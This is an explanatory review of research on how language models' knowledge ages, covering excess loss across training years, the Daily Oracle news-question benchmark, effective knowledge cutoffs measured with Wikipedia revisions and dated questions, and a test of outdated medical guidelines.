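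L(s,t) is the loss of the model trained on text from year s when tested on text from year t. The excess loss, L(s,t) − L(t,t), is how much worse that model does than the one trained on text from the test year. Subtracting L(t,t) removes differences in difficulty between test years, as the control did in the DeepMind study, but here the comparison model is trained only on text from the test year.

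Suppose, with invented numbers, that the losses are:

| | Tested on 2014 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2014 | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| Trained on 2022 | 2.96 | 3.00 |

The older model's loss rises by 0.22 between the two tests. However, the newer model has a loss of 3.00 on the 2022 text, and the older model's loss there is only 0.12 higher, which means its perplexity is about 13% higher. On the 2014 text, the newer model's loss is 0.06 higher than the older model's.

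In all three training sets, excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the training and test years moved apart. It was also larger for models trained on earlier text and tested on later text than for the reverse. Thomas and colleagues reported the sizes in heatmaps and gave no numbers in the text, so the size of the effect is less well documented than the pattern.

The smooth growth is evidence that the wider crawl of 2017 is not the only cause. If it were, models from before 2017 would do worse on text from every later year by roughly the same amount, and models from 2018 onwards would show hardly any effect.

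### Why predicting the future is harder

An obvious reason for the asymmetry is that the web keeps old pages. A snapshot from 2022 contains many pages from 2014 and many later references to that year, while one from 2014 contains nothing about 2022. The wider crawl would add to the asymmetry, since a broad sample includes most of the kinds of pages in a narrow one. Röttger and Pierrehumbert had earlier found the same asymmetry in Reddit comments.

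But the asymmetry could also mean that text from some years makes better models in general. Subtracting L(t,t) removes the difficulty of the test year but not the quality of the training year. In the invented example, suppose that an eight-year gap adds the same loss in both directions. That added loss would be the average of the two excess losses, 0.09. The remaining 0.03 would be the extra loss from the 2014 text being worse training data, which raises the older model's excess loss to 0.12 and lowers the newer one's to 0.06. The four losses alone aren't enough to determine whether this is right or whether predicting later text is harder than predicting earlier text.

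Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that training years do differ in quality. Yan and colleagues trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, with about 100 billion tokens each. They tested the models on headlines about public companies. Each model's relative perplexity began to rise around the end of its training data and kept rising steadily.

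They also gave the models standard tests with no connection to recent events: choosing a sensible ending for a short passage (HellaSwag), answering school science questions (ARC) and judging everyday physical situations (PIQA). These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the twelve, before any instruction tuning:

| Training year | HellaSwag | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
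| 2013 | 48.8 | 67.2 | 34.6 | 69.8 |
| 2016 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| 2017 | 51.3 | 69.3 | 39.3 | 71.1 |
| 2024 | 54.6 | 71.6 | 40.2 | 71.3 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models perform similarly whatever their year. After instruction tuning, the models' averages over seven tests ranged only from 39.4 to 41.8. One of the seven, MMLU, is uninformative because every model scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions about academic knowledge.

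The small differences mostly favour newer text. The largest year-to-year change on HellaSwag is the rise from 2016 to 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage, and the other three scores rose that year too. Leaked answers can't explain the rise, since all of these tests came out after 2017. With one training run per year, it could still be chance.

*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 6 billion parameters trained on Common Crawl snapshots in date order. Starting from the model as it stood after the 2021 data, the researchers ran the last phase of training, in which the updates to the parameters gradually shrink, separately on 2021 data and on 2024 data. The model averaged 71.7% on a set of general benchmarks when it finished on 2021 data and 73.2% when it finished on 2024 data. Fabre and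 colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the snapshots.

So some of the performance loss that seems to come from training on older text probably comes from that text being lower quality. This may not matter to a developer choosing data, since newer text is better either way. But it does affect estimates of how quickly a finished model goes out of date, because the loss from lower-quality training text is present at release and doesn't grow.

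### How much old text to keep

Developers usually train on many years of snapshots at once. Thomas and colleagues therefore compared two models at each cutoff, one trained on FineWeb text from all years up to that cutoff and one trained on only the last five years. Both models got the same amount of text, so older documents replaced some of the newer ones in the first model's training data. They then measured each model's perplexity on text from the following year.

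The five-year model usually did better on web text and on PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, but neither model had a clear advantage on arXiv abstracts. Thomas and colleagues suggest that developers sample old text less often as it ages rather than discard it.

A simple way to choose between models is to compare them on the target kind of text from the latest year. The model that did better on this test also did better the next year in 97% of cases. For web text, a test from five years earlier picked the better model only 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

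### Can fresh labels make up for old pretraining text?

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning old models on new labels. Longpre and colleagues estimated that in April of that year, about 58% of the models people downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were variants of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 or T5, all pretrained before 2020. Using these older models would do no harm if new labels could fully make up for old pretraining text.

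To find out, they pretrained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 collected in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They took five of the dated tasks of Luu and colleagues, fine-tuned each model separately on labels from each period, and tested every combination on every test year. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared only models with the same labels and the same test. The table shows the average number of points lost for each year between the training text and the test:

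| Task | Mismatched labels | Mismatched pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the news publisher | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| Summarising news | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| Party affiliation from tweets | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Classifying names in tweets | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Identifying the AI conference | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 |

Labels matter about seven times as much on average, in line with the 2021 findings. They also mattered when Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability. For the same number of labelled examples, drawing them all from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the following year by an average of 2.63 points.

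The age of the pretraining text still had an effect when the labels were recent. Longpre and colleagues tested models on politicians' tweets from 2021. With labels from 2020–2021, the model pretrained on text from 2013 scored 91.9%, while those pretrained on text from 2016, 2019 and 2022 scored 93.7%, 93.7% and 93.8%. On this task, pretraining text that was five years old made almost no difference, and text that was eight years old lowered the score by about two points. With labels from 2009–2013, the 2022 model scored only 69.0%.

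The average of 0.41 points includes mismatches in both directions, mostly from models newer than the test, so it doesn't measure how much a model loses with each year after its training. The news tests cover 2010 to 2016, and the pretraining text was older than the test in only two of the sixteen pairings of pretraining year and test year. For example, in identifying the publishers of articles from 2010, with labels from that year, the model pretrained on 2013 text scored 93.7% and the one pretrained on 2022 text scored 90.5%. Longpre and colleagues found that scores fell more steeply when the test was newer than the pretraining text, so 0.41 probably understates the yearly loss from going out of date on these tasks. Individual scores are also noisy. On articles from 2016, the model pretrained on 2019 text did worse than both the 2013 and the 2022 models.

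Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 20 million parameters and found no clear effect of pretraining age. The average effect was 0.08 points a year, and on one of the news tasks the effect was reversed. They suggest that models this small may lack the capacity to pick up subtle information about time. With only two sizes tested, we can't say how much more a model of today's size would lose.

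The losses in both directions affect comparisons between models from different years. An old model looks worse on a new test partly because of its age, and an old test can make a new model look worse than it is.

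## How fast does accuracy fall on questions drawn from daily news?

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) measures how often models answer questions about the news wrongly, which their loss on web text does not show. It introduces Daily Oracle, a dated question set that grows every day, and uses it to test eight finished models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on news from January 2020 to December 2024. All eight did worse as the questions got newer. It is harder to tell how much of the fall comes from outdated training text, because language models wrote the questions and the experiment has no control model.

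### From a news article to a question

The articles come from a collection of news pages that Common Crawl updates daily. Dai and colleagues kept those from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. For each day they picked six articles, three at random and three from the most heavily covered stories. Language models did the rest in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 summarised the article and stated the new event it reported. Articles that reported nothing new went no further.
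2. GPT-4 wrote two true/false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two questions with short answers. Its instructions were to imagine testing people from a week or a month earlier.
3. GPT-4 wrote three plausible wrong answers to each short-answer question, which made it multiple choice.
4. GPT-3.5 scored every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, and the researchers kept those with at least 13 of the 14 points.

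Each question was scored on seven criteria: the article confirms the answer, nobody could have known the answer before the article came out, the question gives away nothing that was news that day, the answer is a matter of fact, the question names a clear time, the public would care, and the answer isn't obvious. A question needed at least 13 of 14 points to pass. About 17 of a possible 24 questions passed each day, giving 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions in total.

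One true/false question was whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously, by March 2024, to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. The answer was yes. A multiple-choice question was where the second known human case of bird flu in the US would be reported. The options were California, Texas, New York and Florida, and the answer was Texas.

To check the filter, four people scored a random sample of 60 questions on the same criteria. Their consensus matched the filter's scores 89.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the filter works, because the sample included only questions that had already passed. The filter had given each one full marks on at least six criteria. A filter that gave full marks to everything would also agree with people most of the time if most of the questions were good.

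The four people did not agree much. Their average Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.26. It was lowest, at 0.02, on whether anyone could have known the answer before the article came out. Kappa can be low simply because nearly all the scores are the same, so the questions may still be fine. But a question is a forecast only if its answer could not have been known beforehand, and at least one of the published examples fails this test. It is about how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers can work out years ahead.

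### Recall before the cutoff, forecasting after it

The same question can test recall in one model and forecasting in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a stated cutoff of April 2024, after the TikTok vote, so the question tests its recall. GPT-4's stated cutoff is April 2023, so it has to forecast the vote from what it learned about Congress and TikTok up to then. Both models get the question in the future tense, with a prompt that describes the model as an expert forecaster.

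Even an excellent model should therefore become less accurate at the cutoff, since nobody could be sure in April 2023 how a committee would vote eleven months later. A fall before the cutoff is more surprising, because the model's training text covers events from that period.

### How far the scores fell

Between the start and the end of the period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple choice. Dai and colleagues report these as declines of 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative to the starting accuracy. In percentage points, accuracy fell by 13.9 on true/false questions and 6.6 on multiple choice. Guessing would get 50% of the true/false questions and 25% of the multiple-choice ones right, so by the end of 2024 the average model did barely better than chance on true/false questions but about twice as well as chance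 on multiple choice.

The multiple-choice figure depends heavily on where the period ends. The first version of the study stopped at September 2024 and reported a fall from 58.30% to 44.74%, a relative decline of 23.26%. Adding three months of questions halved the reported decline, though the starting averages are identical in both versions. Some of the difference may be chance, since there are only about 270 multiple-choice questions a month and one model's score on that many can easily be off by three points. But if accuracy really rose in those months, the questions must have become easier, because the models hadn't changed and couldn't have learned about later events.

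Refusals lowered some of the scores. The models were instructed to answer every question, but some declined anyway, and the researchers counted every refusal as an error. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, both from the French company Mistral, refused most often, declining roughly 10 to 30% of the true/false questions. Mixtral's accuracy on those questions fell from 57.83% in 2020 to 36.29% in 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing.

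Dai and colleagues count refusals as wrong, arguing that they are unsatisfactory to the user and a sign that the model lacks usable knowledge. This is reasonable, although it means that a model scores higher by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. Counting refusals as wrong also affects the average. Between 2020 and the first nine months of 2024, the average yearly score on true/false questions fell by 11.2 points across all eight models and by 8.8 points without the two from Mistral. The decline is smaller when the researchers leave out refusals, but it persists.

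### Does the decline speed up at the cutoff?

Five of the models have a stated cutoff. For these, Dai and colleagues calculated how much accuracy changed from one year to the next, separately for the time before and after the cutoff. These are their figures for questions up to September 2024, in per cent:

| Model | Stated cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
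|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77 | −11.97 | −6.26 | −12.82 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83 | −1.96 | −4.23 | −18.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33 | −3.43 | +0.14 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −1.95 | −6.50 | −2.21 | −1.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.41 | −5.28 | −4.46 | −2.33 |

The most quoted result is for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the yearly decline in accuracy grows from 4.23% to 18.47% (18.54% with the last three months of 2024 included). These percentages are also relative changes. For example, Mixtral's true/false accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points a year, which is reported as a yearly change of −10.93%.

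In four of the ten comparisons, the decline did not steepen: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on true/false questions, and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on multiple choice. In a fifth, GPT-3.5 on multiple choice, a tiny rise became a tiny fall. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were already close to 60% on true/false questions when their training data ended, so they had little room to fall before reaching the level of guessing. Some figures are also based on little data, with only two months of questions after Gemma 2's cutoff and five after Claude's.

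If the "before" and "after" figures together covered every month of the period, the overall average would have to lie between them, but in seven of the ten cases it doesn't. Claude's overall yearly change on true/false questions, for instance, is −4.47%, smaller than both figures in the table. The columns must therefore leave out some months or use a different calculation, and they are best read as rough indications.

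*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores before and after the cutoff for the same five models. All five scored lower after the cutoff on both multiple-choice and true/false questions, even where the yearly decline did not get steeper. The drops ranged from 2 points (Gemma 2) to 19 points (Claude), both on true/false questions. GPT-4 fell from 68% to 53% on multiple choice and from 65% to 57% on true/false.

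Dai and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each model's multiple-choice scores from 2020 onward, refitting it as they added each month, and found that the line became steeper after the cutoff. This is weaker evidence of a turning point than it seems, because the line would steepen after the cutoff even if nothing special happened there. Scores were roughly flat until late 2021. If accuracy is flat and then falls at a constant rate, a line fitted to the whole period keeps getting steeper for years, because the flat part makes up less and less of it.

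### Answering with articles in the prompt

In a second experiment, the models could read older news before answering. Dai and colleagues collected 1.2 million articles published since January 2019. For each question, a program called BM25 picked the five best matches, and the prompt included up to 512 words of each. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. To keep the answer out of the prompt, the researchers let the program search only articles published before the question's resolution date, the day the source article came out. They also set a retrieval cutoff, such as March 2024, and hid everything published later.

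For example, one question was how Uber and Lyft would respond to a planned Minnesota law on drivers' pay. It was based on a May 2024 article in which the companies announced that they would leave the state if the law passed. Without any articles, Mixtral answered that they would reduce their services. With a retrieval cutoff of 1 March 2024, it received five older reports, including one about Uber's threat in 2023 to cut most of its service in the state, and correctly answered that the companies would plan to leave. None of these reports contained the answer, but they made it much easier to guess.

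As the retrieval cutoff moved later, Mixtral answered true/false questions more accurately and refused less often, though its accuracy usually dropped soon after each cutoff. Llama 3 improved on multiple choice when the articles were newer than its training data. When the retrieval cutoff came before its training cutoff, it could do worse than with no articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did worse with retrieval. Dai and colleagues suggest that its training already covered the events well and that irrelevant articles interfered with its answers. Even with retrieval, accuracy declined over the years in every case.

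When the models were also given the source article, which tested reading comprehension instead of forecasting, accuracy rose to around 90% for all of them except GPT-3.5, which did markedly worse, especially on true/false questions. The high accuracy is good evidence that most of the questions have a clear answer. Even with the article, most of the models did slightly worse on newer questions.

### Outdated representations or changing questions?

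Dai and colleagues attribute this remaining decline to "outdated representations". On this view, a stale model's knowledge of how people use words and names is out of date along with its facts, so it reads a new article less well than an old one. They conclude that retrieval can't fully replace further training.

The explanation that the models' representations are outdated fits the finding of Lazaridou and colleagues that stale models misjudge familiar words in changed circumstances. But in their own reading test, the stale model did as well as the one with newer training text. Daily Oracle has no such comparison, so the decline it reports could also come from harder articles and questions, or from a growing share of wrong answers in the answer key. The models in the 2021 test were small and much worse at reading comprehension than GPT-4, so the result isn't decisive, but it doesn't support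 the explanation.

The closed-book scores offer a partial substitute for a control, because models with different cutoffs answered the same questions. These are the average multiple-choice accuracies for each year, in per cent (2024 runs to September):

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.27 | 50.36 | 44.43 | 41.43 | 42.32 |
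| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.44 | 54.18 | 50.66 | 47.94 | 45.97 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.59 | 70.62 | 66.75 | 56.40 | 50.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.86 | 77.67 | 74.32 | 69.37 | 61.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.87 | 50.71 | 46.81 | 45.20 | 43.65 |

All five models did worse on questions from 2022 news than on questions from 2021 news. GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in 2021, lost 5.9 points. The other four lost between 3.4 and 3.9 points, although their stated cutoffs were all later than 2022. So most of the fall can't come from a lack of any text about 2022, and only about two of GPT-3.5's 5.9 points seem to come from passing its cutoff. On 2023 questions, GPT-4 lost 10.4 points and Claude, whose training data covered the whole year, lost 5.0, so about half of GPT-4's loss seems to come from going out of date. The comparison is rough, because the models differ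 in much more than their cutoffs.

The part of the fall that all the models share may come from gaps in their training data or from the questions becoming harder. Dai and colleagues noticed that accuracy dropped faster for all the models from about September 2021, and they suspect that common training sets contain less text about the years after that date than about the years before it. They add that many websites began to block crawlers after the release of ChatGPT. If they are right, the shared fall is also a result of outdated knowledge, which begins before the stated cutoff.

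Dai and colleagues give some grounds for thinking that the questions stayed comparable. The mix of subjects was fairly stable over the five years, and the automatic process gives the questions a uniform style. They also examined questions that users had posted on forecasting sites. Only 28% of a random sample of 50 were well defined, and few were from before October 2022. Models' accuracy on those questions went up and down with no clear trend. The researchers attribute this to noise and may well be right, but the steady decline appears only in the questions that language models wrote. A stable mix of subjects also doesn't guarantee that questions on politics, for example, were equally difficult in 2020 and 2024.

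*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific weakness. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions made from them lean towards unusual events that came true. One Daily Oracle question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, which is a clue that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of the questions are too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

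To see how far such clues could take a model, they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small model from 2021, on earlier Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones without articles. It scored up to 80% on multiple-choice questions (reported in their appendix) and over 80% on true/false questions (reported in their main text). A model from 2021 can't know what happened in 2024, so it must have picked up patterns in the wording of the questions and options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hadn't trained on the questions, scored 61.79% on multiple choice in 2024.

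When Paleka and colleagues made new multiple-choice questions by the same method, using the newer model DeepSeek V3 and better prompts, DeBERTa's accuracy was 55%. The strength of the clues therefore depends on the model that writes the questions. Dai and colleagues switched to a different question-writing model in late 2024, when the average multiple-choice score rose by about seven points. The new model may have written wrong options that were easier to spot. Nobody has shown this, but it explains the rise better than any change in the models being tested. Dai and colleagues warn that an ageing question-writing model could bias the benchmark unless they upgrade it, but each upgrade risks a similar break in the scores.

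### Scores for newer models

The project's website adds new questions every day, but its published analysis covers the same eight models and stops at December 2024. Öncel and colleagues, whose main aim was to see whether further training on newer text raises scores, tested six more recent open models. Gemma 3 has a cutoff of August 2024 and the others of December 2023. These are their accuracies before any further training, in per cent:

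| Model | Parameters | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 38 | 44 | 59 | 56 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 37 | 43 | 55 | 54 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 37 | 38 | 60 | 57 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 48 | 46 | 61 | 58 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 53 | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 55 | 49 | 74 | 64 |

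All six models did worse on true/false questions about events after their training data ended, and the two largest declined the most. On multiple choice, the three smallest did better on the later events. Öncel and colleagues point out that the correct answers are not evenly spread over the options, so a model that favours one letter can gain or lose when the spread changes. But the three models also improved on a version of the F1 score that gives each option equal weight, so a change in the spread doesn't explain the rise. The later questions were probably easier to answer without knowing the news.

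If the questions became easier, that has hidden part of the decline caused by models going out of date. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6 points on multiple choice, while the smallest models, which had little knowledge of the news to lose, gained between 1 and 6. Llama's loss might have been larger on questions of constant difficulty. In 2022, by contrast, the models' scores fell together, which suggested that harder questions might be exaggerating the decline. The yearly percentages from Daily Oracle therefore reflect both the ageing of the models and changes in the questions, which can raise or lower scores.

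## Where does a model's knowledge end, and why does it thin out before the cutoff?

Dai and colleagues used the cutoff date that each model's developer stated, and the models' scores on Daily Oracle began to fall before those dates. A stated cutoff is a single date for a training set that mixes many sources, and tests of models often show that their knowledge ends earlier, sometimes by years.

### Which version of a page does the model know best?

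Wikipedia keeps the past versions of its pages, so a researcher can find out which version a model predicts best. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) uses this to define a model's effective cutoff for each source in its training data as the date of the version the model matches most closely. In the paper's example, a chatbot that someone asks for tax advice may have a stated cutoff of 2023 but have learned tax rules from 2022.

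They chose about 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages and downloaded a copy of each as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each copy. If a model trained on the March 2020 version of the page on Liverpool, it should predict that wording better than the wording from 2017 or 2022. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities, because a page sometimes becomes a redirect for a month, and averaged the rest. They rescaled each model's averages so that the month with the lowest average scored 0 and the month with the highest scored 1. The month that scored 0 is the model's effective cutoff.

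Rescaling lets us compare models with very different perplexities, but it hides how deep each dip is. Even a model that predicts its best month only slightly better than the others gets a score of 0 for that month. Many of the dips are broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading an effective cutoff as a spread of dates.

News articles rarely change after publication, so researchers looked for the month in which perplexity on them starts to rise. They used 500 *New York Times* articles a month from January 2016 to July 2020, and could not go further because Common Crawl had removed the newspaper's articles from its recent snapshots over copyright. For every model they tested this way, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the web text in its training set ended. The stated and effective cutoffs therefore agreed for this source.

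### Old copies in new snapshots

On Wikipedia, the stated cutoff matched the measured one only for the older models. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, repeated three times. All three models had a sharp dip in perplexity on Wikipedia text from that month.

RedPajama is a later set of open models that imitates Meta's LLaMA. Its training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the models best predicted versions of Wikipedia pages from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens from several training sets, searched them for text resembling their Wikipedia pages, and matched each document they found to the closest monthly version. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data matched versions from before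 2023, and the largest group dated from around 2019.

Most of these older versions came from Common Crawl. A 2023 snapshot contains versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016, partly because other websites copy the pages and don't update them. RefinedWeb, the web collection behind the Falcon models, excludes Wikipedia's own site. A Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020, because it had learned from copies on other sites.

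Developers try to remove repeated text before training, but the software misses copies that differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents in C4 that differed only in spacing, and copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere that differed only in citation numbers. They even found exact duplicates in RedPajama's data.

The best evidence that repetition sets a model's effective cutoff comes from two versions of Pythia, one trained on the Pile as released and the other on the Pile without its deliberate repeats. The second version did not show the first's sharp dip at March 2020, and its effective cutoff was earlier, closer to the dates of the old copies in the web text. Changing the model's size did not move the dip. Pythia models from under one billion to 12 billion parameters dipped at the same month, and so did LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion.

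An effective cutoff of this kind marks the centre of a model's knowledge of a source, and the model may also know some later facts. RedPajama trained on the 2023 Wikipedia copy, so it may have learned who won an election in 2022 even though it predicts the 2019 wording better than the 2023 wording. Researchers need to ask a model about events to find where its knowledge runs out. The method in *Dated Data* also requires the probability the model assigns to every token, which the companies behind closed models rarely provide.

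### Finding the break with dated questions

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates where a model's knowledge ends from its answers alone. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by topic within each day, and selected stories that had appeared in an average of ten outlets. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, drafted about 8,400 questions from these stories. The researchers checked them all by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week, whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. One question that met their criteria asked who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare). They rejected one that asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because the holiday always falls on 5 May.

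Each model answers every question in a few words and is instructed to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83).

An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average score changes abruptly. It divides the scores, in date order, into segments and adds up the squared distance of each score from its segment's average. More segments always fit the scores better, so the algorithm applies a fixed penalty for each break and keeps a break only if it reduces this sum by more than the penalty. Suppose that eight questions in date order get the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0. With no break, the average is 1 and the squared distances add up to 6. With a break in the middle, the averages are 1.75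 and 0.25, and the squared distances add up to 1.5. If the penalty is 2, the algorithm keeps this break because it reduces the sum by 4.5. A second break would reduce the sum by only about 0.25, so the algorithm doesn't add one.

PELT doesn't need to know in advance how many breaks there are, so it can find several in one model. These are some of the results, with the dates that the developers state and those that the models give when asked:

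| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives | Detected breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
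| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, as July 2024, but the model's average score drops from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months earlier. It refuses only 32.2% of the questions after that drop and answers the rest, usually wrongly. When asked for its cutoff, the model gives September 2021, almost three years before the stated date. Asking a model is generally a poor way to find its cutoff, because its training text mostly predates any description of the model. In this case, the answer may come from web pages about GPT-3.5, which had a stated cutoff of September 2021.

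### Models with more than one break

Claude Sonnet 4's average score drops twice, from 1.25 up to February 2023 to 0.93 from then until December 2024, and to 0.05 afterwards. It refuses 28.7% of the questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. The second drop is close to the stated cutoff, but the model's knowledge had been noticeably weaker for nearly two years before it. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers first train a model on text up to one date and later add a smaller amount of newer text, which would leave a drop where each set of text ends.

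That may be true of some models, but the dates in their results suggest another cause as well. Eleven of the 35 models they tested, from nine different developers, have their first break at either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. A change in the questions, or in how much web text covers events from that time on, would better explain the shared dates. The questions can't have become much harder for every model, though, because Grok 3 kept an average of 1.61 until its only break, in December 2024.

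The detected date also depends on how much a model retains. The two Gemma 3 models have the same stated cutoff, but their breaks are four months apart. The smaller one averaged only 0.36 even before its break, which left little room for a visible fall. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averaged 0.04 over the whole period, and the algorithm found no break.

These dates are accurate to within weeks or months at best, because there are only about seven questions a week and a model can guess some of the answers. One question asks who won a tennis semi-final, which a model with no knowledge of the match will get right half the time. Developers may also train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if it has some knowledge of them, so a break can reflect that training as well as missing knowledge. This is why the researchers report refusal rates next to the scores.

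### The stated cutoffs of late 2026

The newest models have stated cutoffs only a few months before their release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a June 2026 cutoff for the model, which came out on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, released in September, and Haiku 5.5, released in October (Anthropic, 2026). A later version of the overview table replaces Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2, which also has a June 2026 cutoff. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra had slightly longer gaps of four to five months.

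For comparison, Meta released Llama 3.1 seven months after its stated cutoff, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B about thirteen months after the date that Pęzik and colleagues give. The lag seems to have shortened, though these are only a few models. On 5 December 2026, the newest training text was at least five months old in the Claude models listed here and seven months old in GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a cutoff for the training data and a cutoff for reliable knowledge. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. Taken literally, that means the model knows the events of spring 2026 about as reliably as those of earlier years. This is doubtful because, in tests, many earlier models knew the last year or more before their cutoffs less well than the years before that.

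### Why the last years are thin

Models learn facts through repetition, and recent facts have had less time to be repeated. When a team appoints a new coach, a few dozen articles may report it that week. Over the following years, match reports, interviews, team histories and encyclopedia pages will mention the coach thousands of times. A model whose training text ends a month after the appointment is trained on only those first few dozen articles, along with thousands of pages that name the previous coach.

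The way developers collect web text adds to this imbalance. Suppose a developer pools one snapshot a month from January 2020 to December 2024. A page published in January 2020 and still online could be in all sixty snapshots, while a page from December 2024 could be in only one. Removing duplicates should even this out, but many repeats get through, as the old Wikipedia copies in RedPajama's data show. The imbalance could help explain why every model's scores fell on Daily Oracle.

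If this is right, a model's knowledge should thin gradually as the cutoff approaches, and thin less for subjects that people write about a lot. In 2026, researchers tested versions of this idea on medical guidelines, programming, and facts about people and organisations.

### Medical guidelines

Professional societies issue treatment guidelines for doctors and revise them as new evidence appears. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used these revisions to build a test called TempoMed-Bench. They collected 23,195 papers that looked like guidelines from a public archive of biomedical papers. Language models then linked each guideline to earlier versions by the same organisation on the same topic and picked out recommendations that had changed. A second model checked these changes, and the 721 that remained each became a multiple-choice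 question. The five options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

The best models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, chose the current recommendation about 71% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 54.9% of the time. Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline, which ranged from 2008 to 2026. Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, while papers have cited the established ones for years.

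It is odd, however, that accuracy doesn't drop at the cutoff. A model can't have read a guideline published after its training ended, so it must be answering those questions some other way. New recommendations usually follow from earlier trials and drug approvals, which the training text may well include. Models may also be able to guess the answer from the options. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 53.6%, while picking one of the five options at random would give 20%. So the test is a better measure of what a model can infer about medicine than of which guidelines it has read. It also has no control model, so part of the steady decline could come from newer questions being harder.

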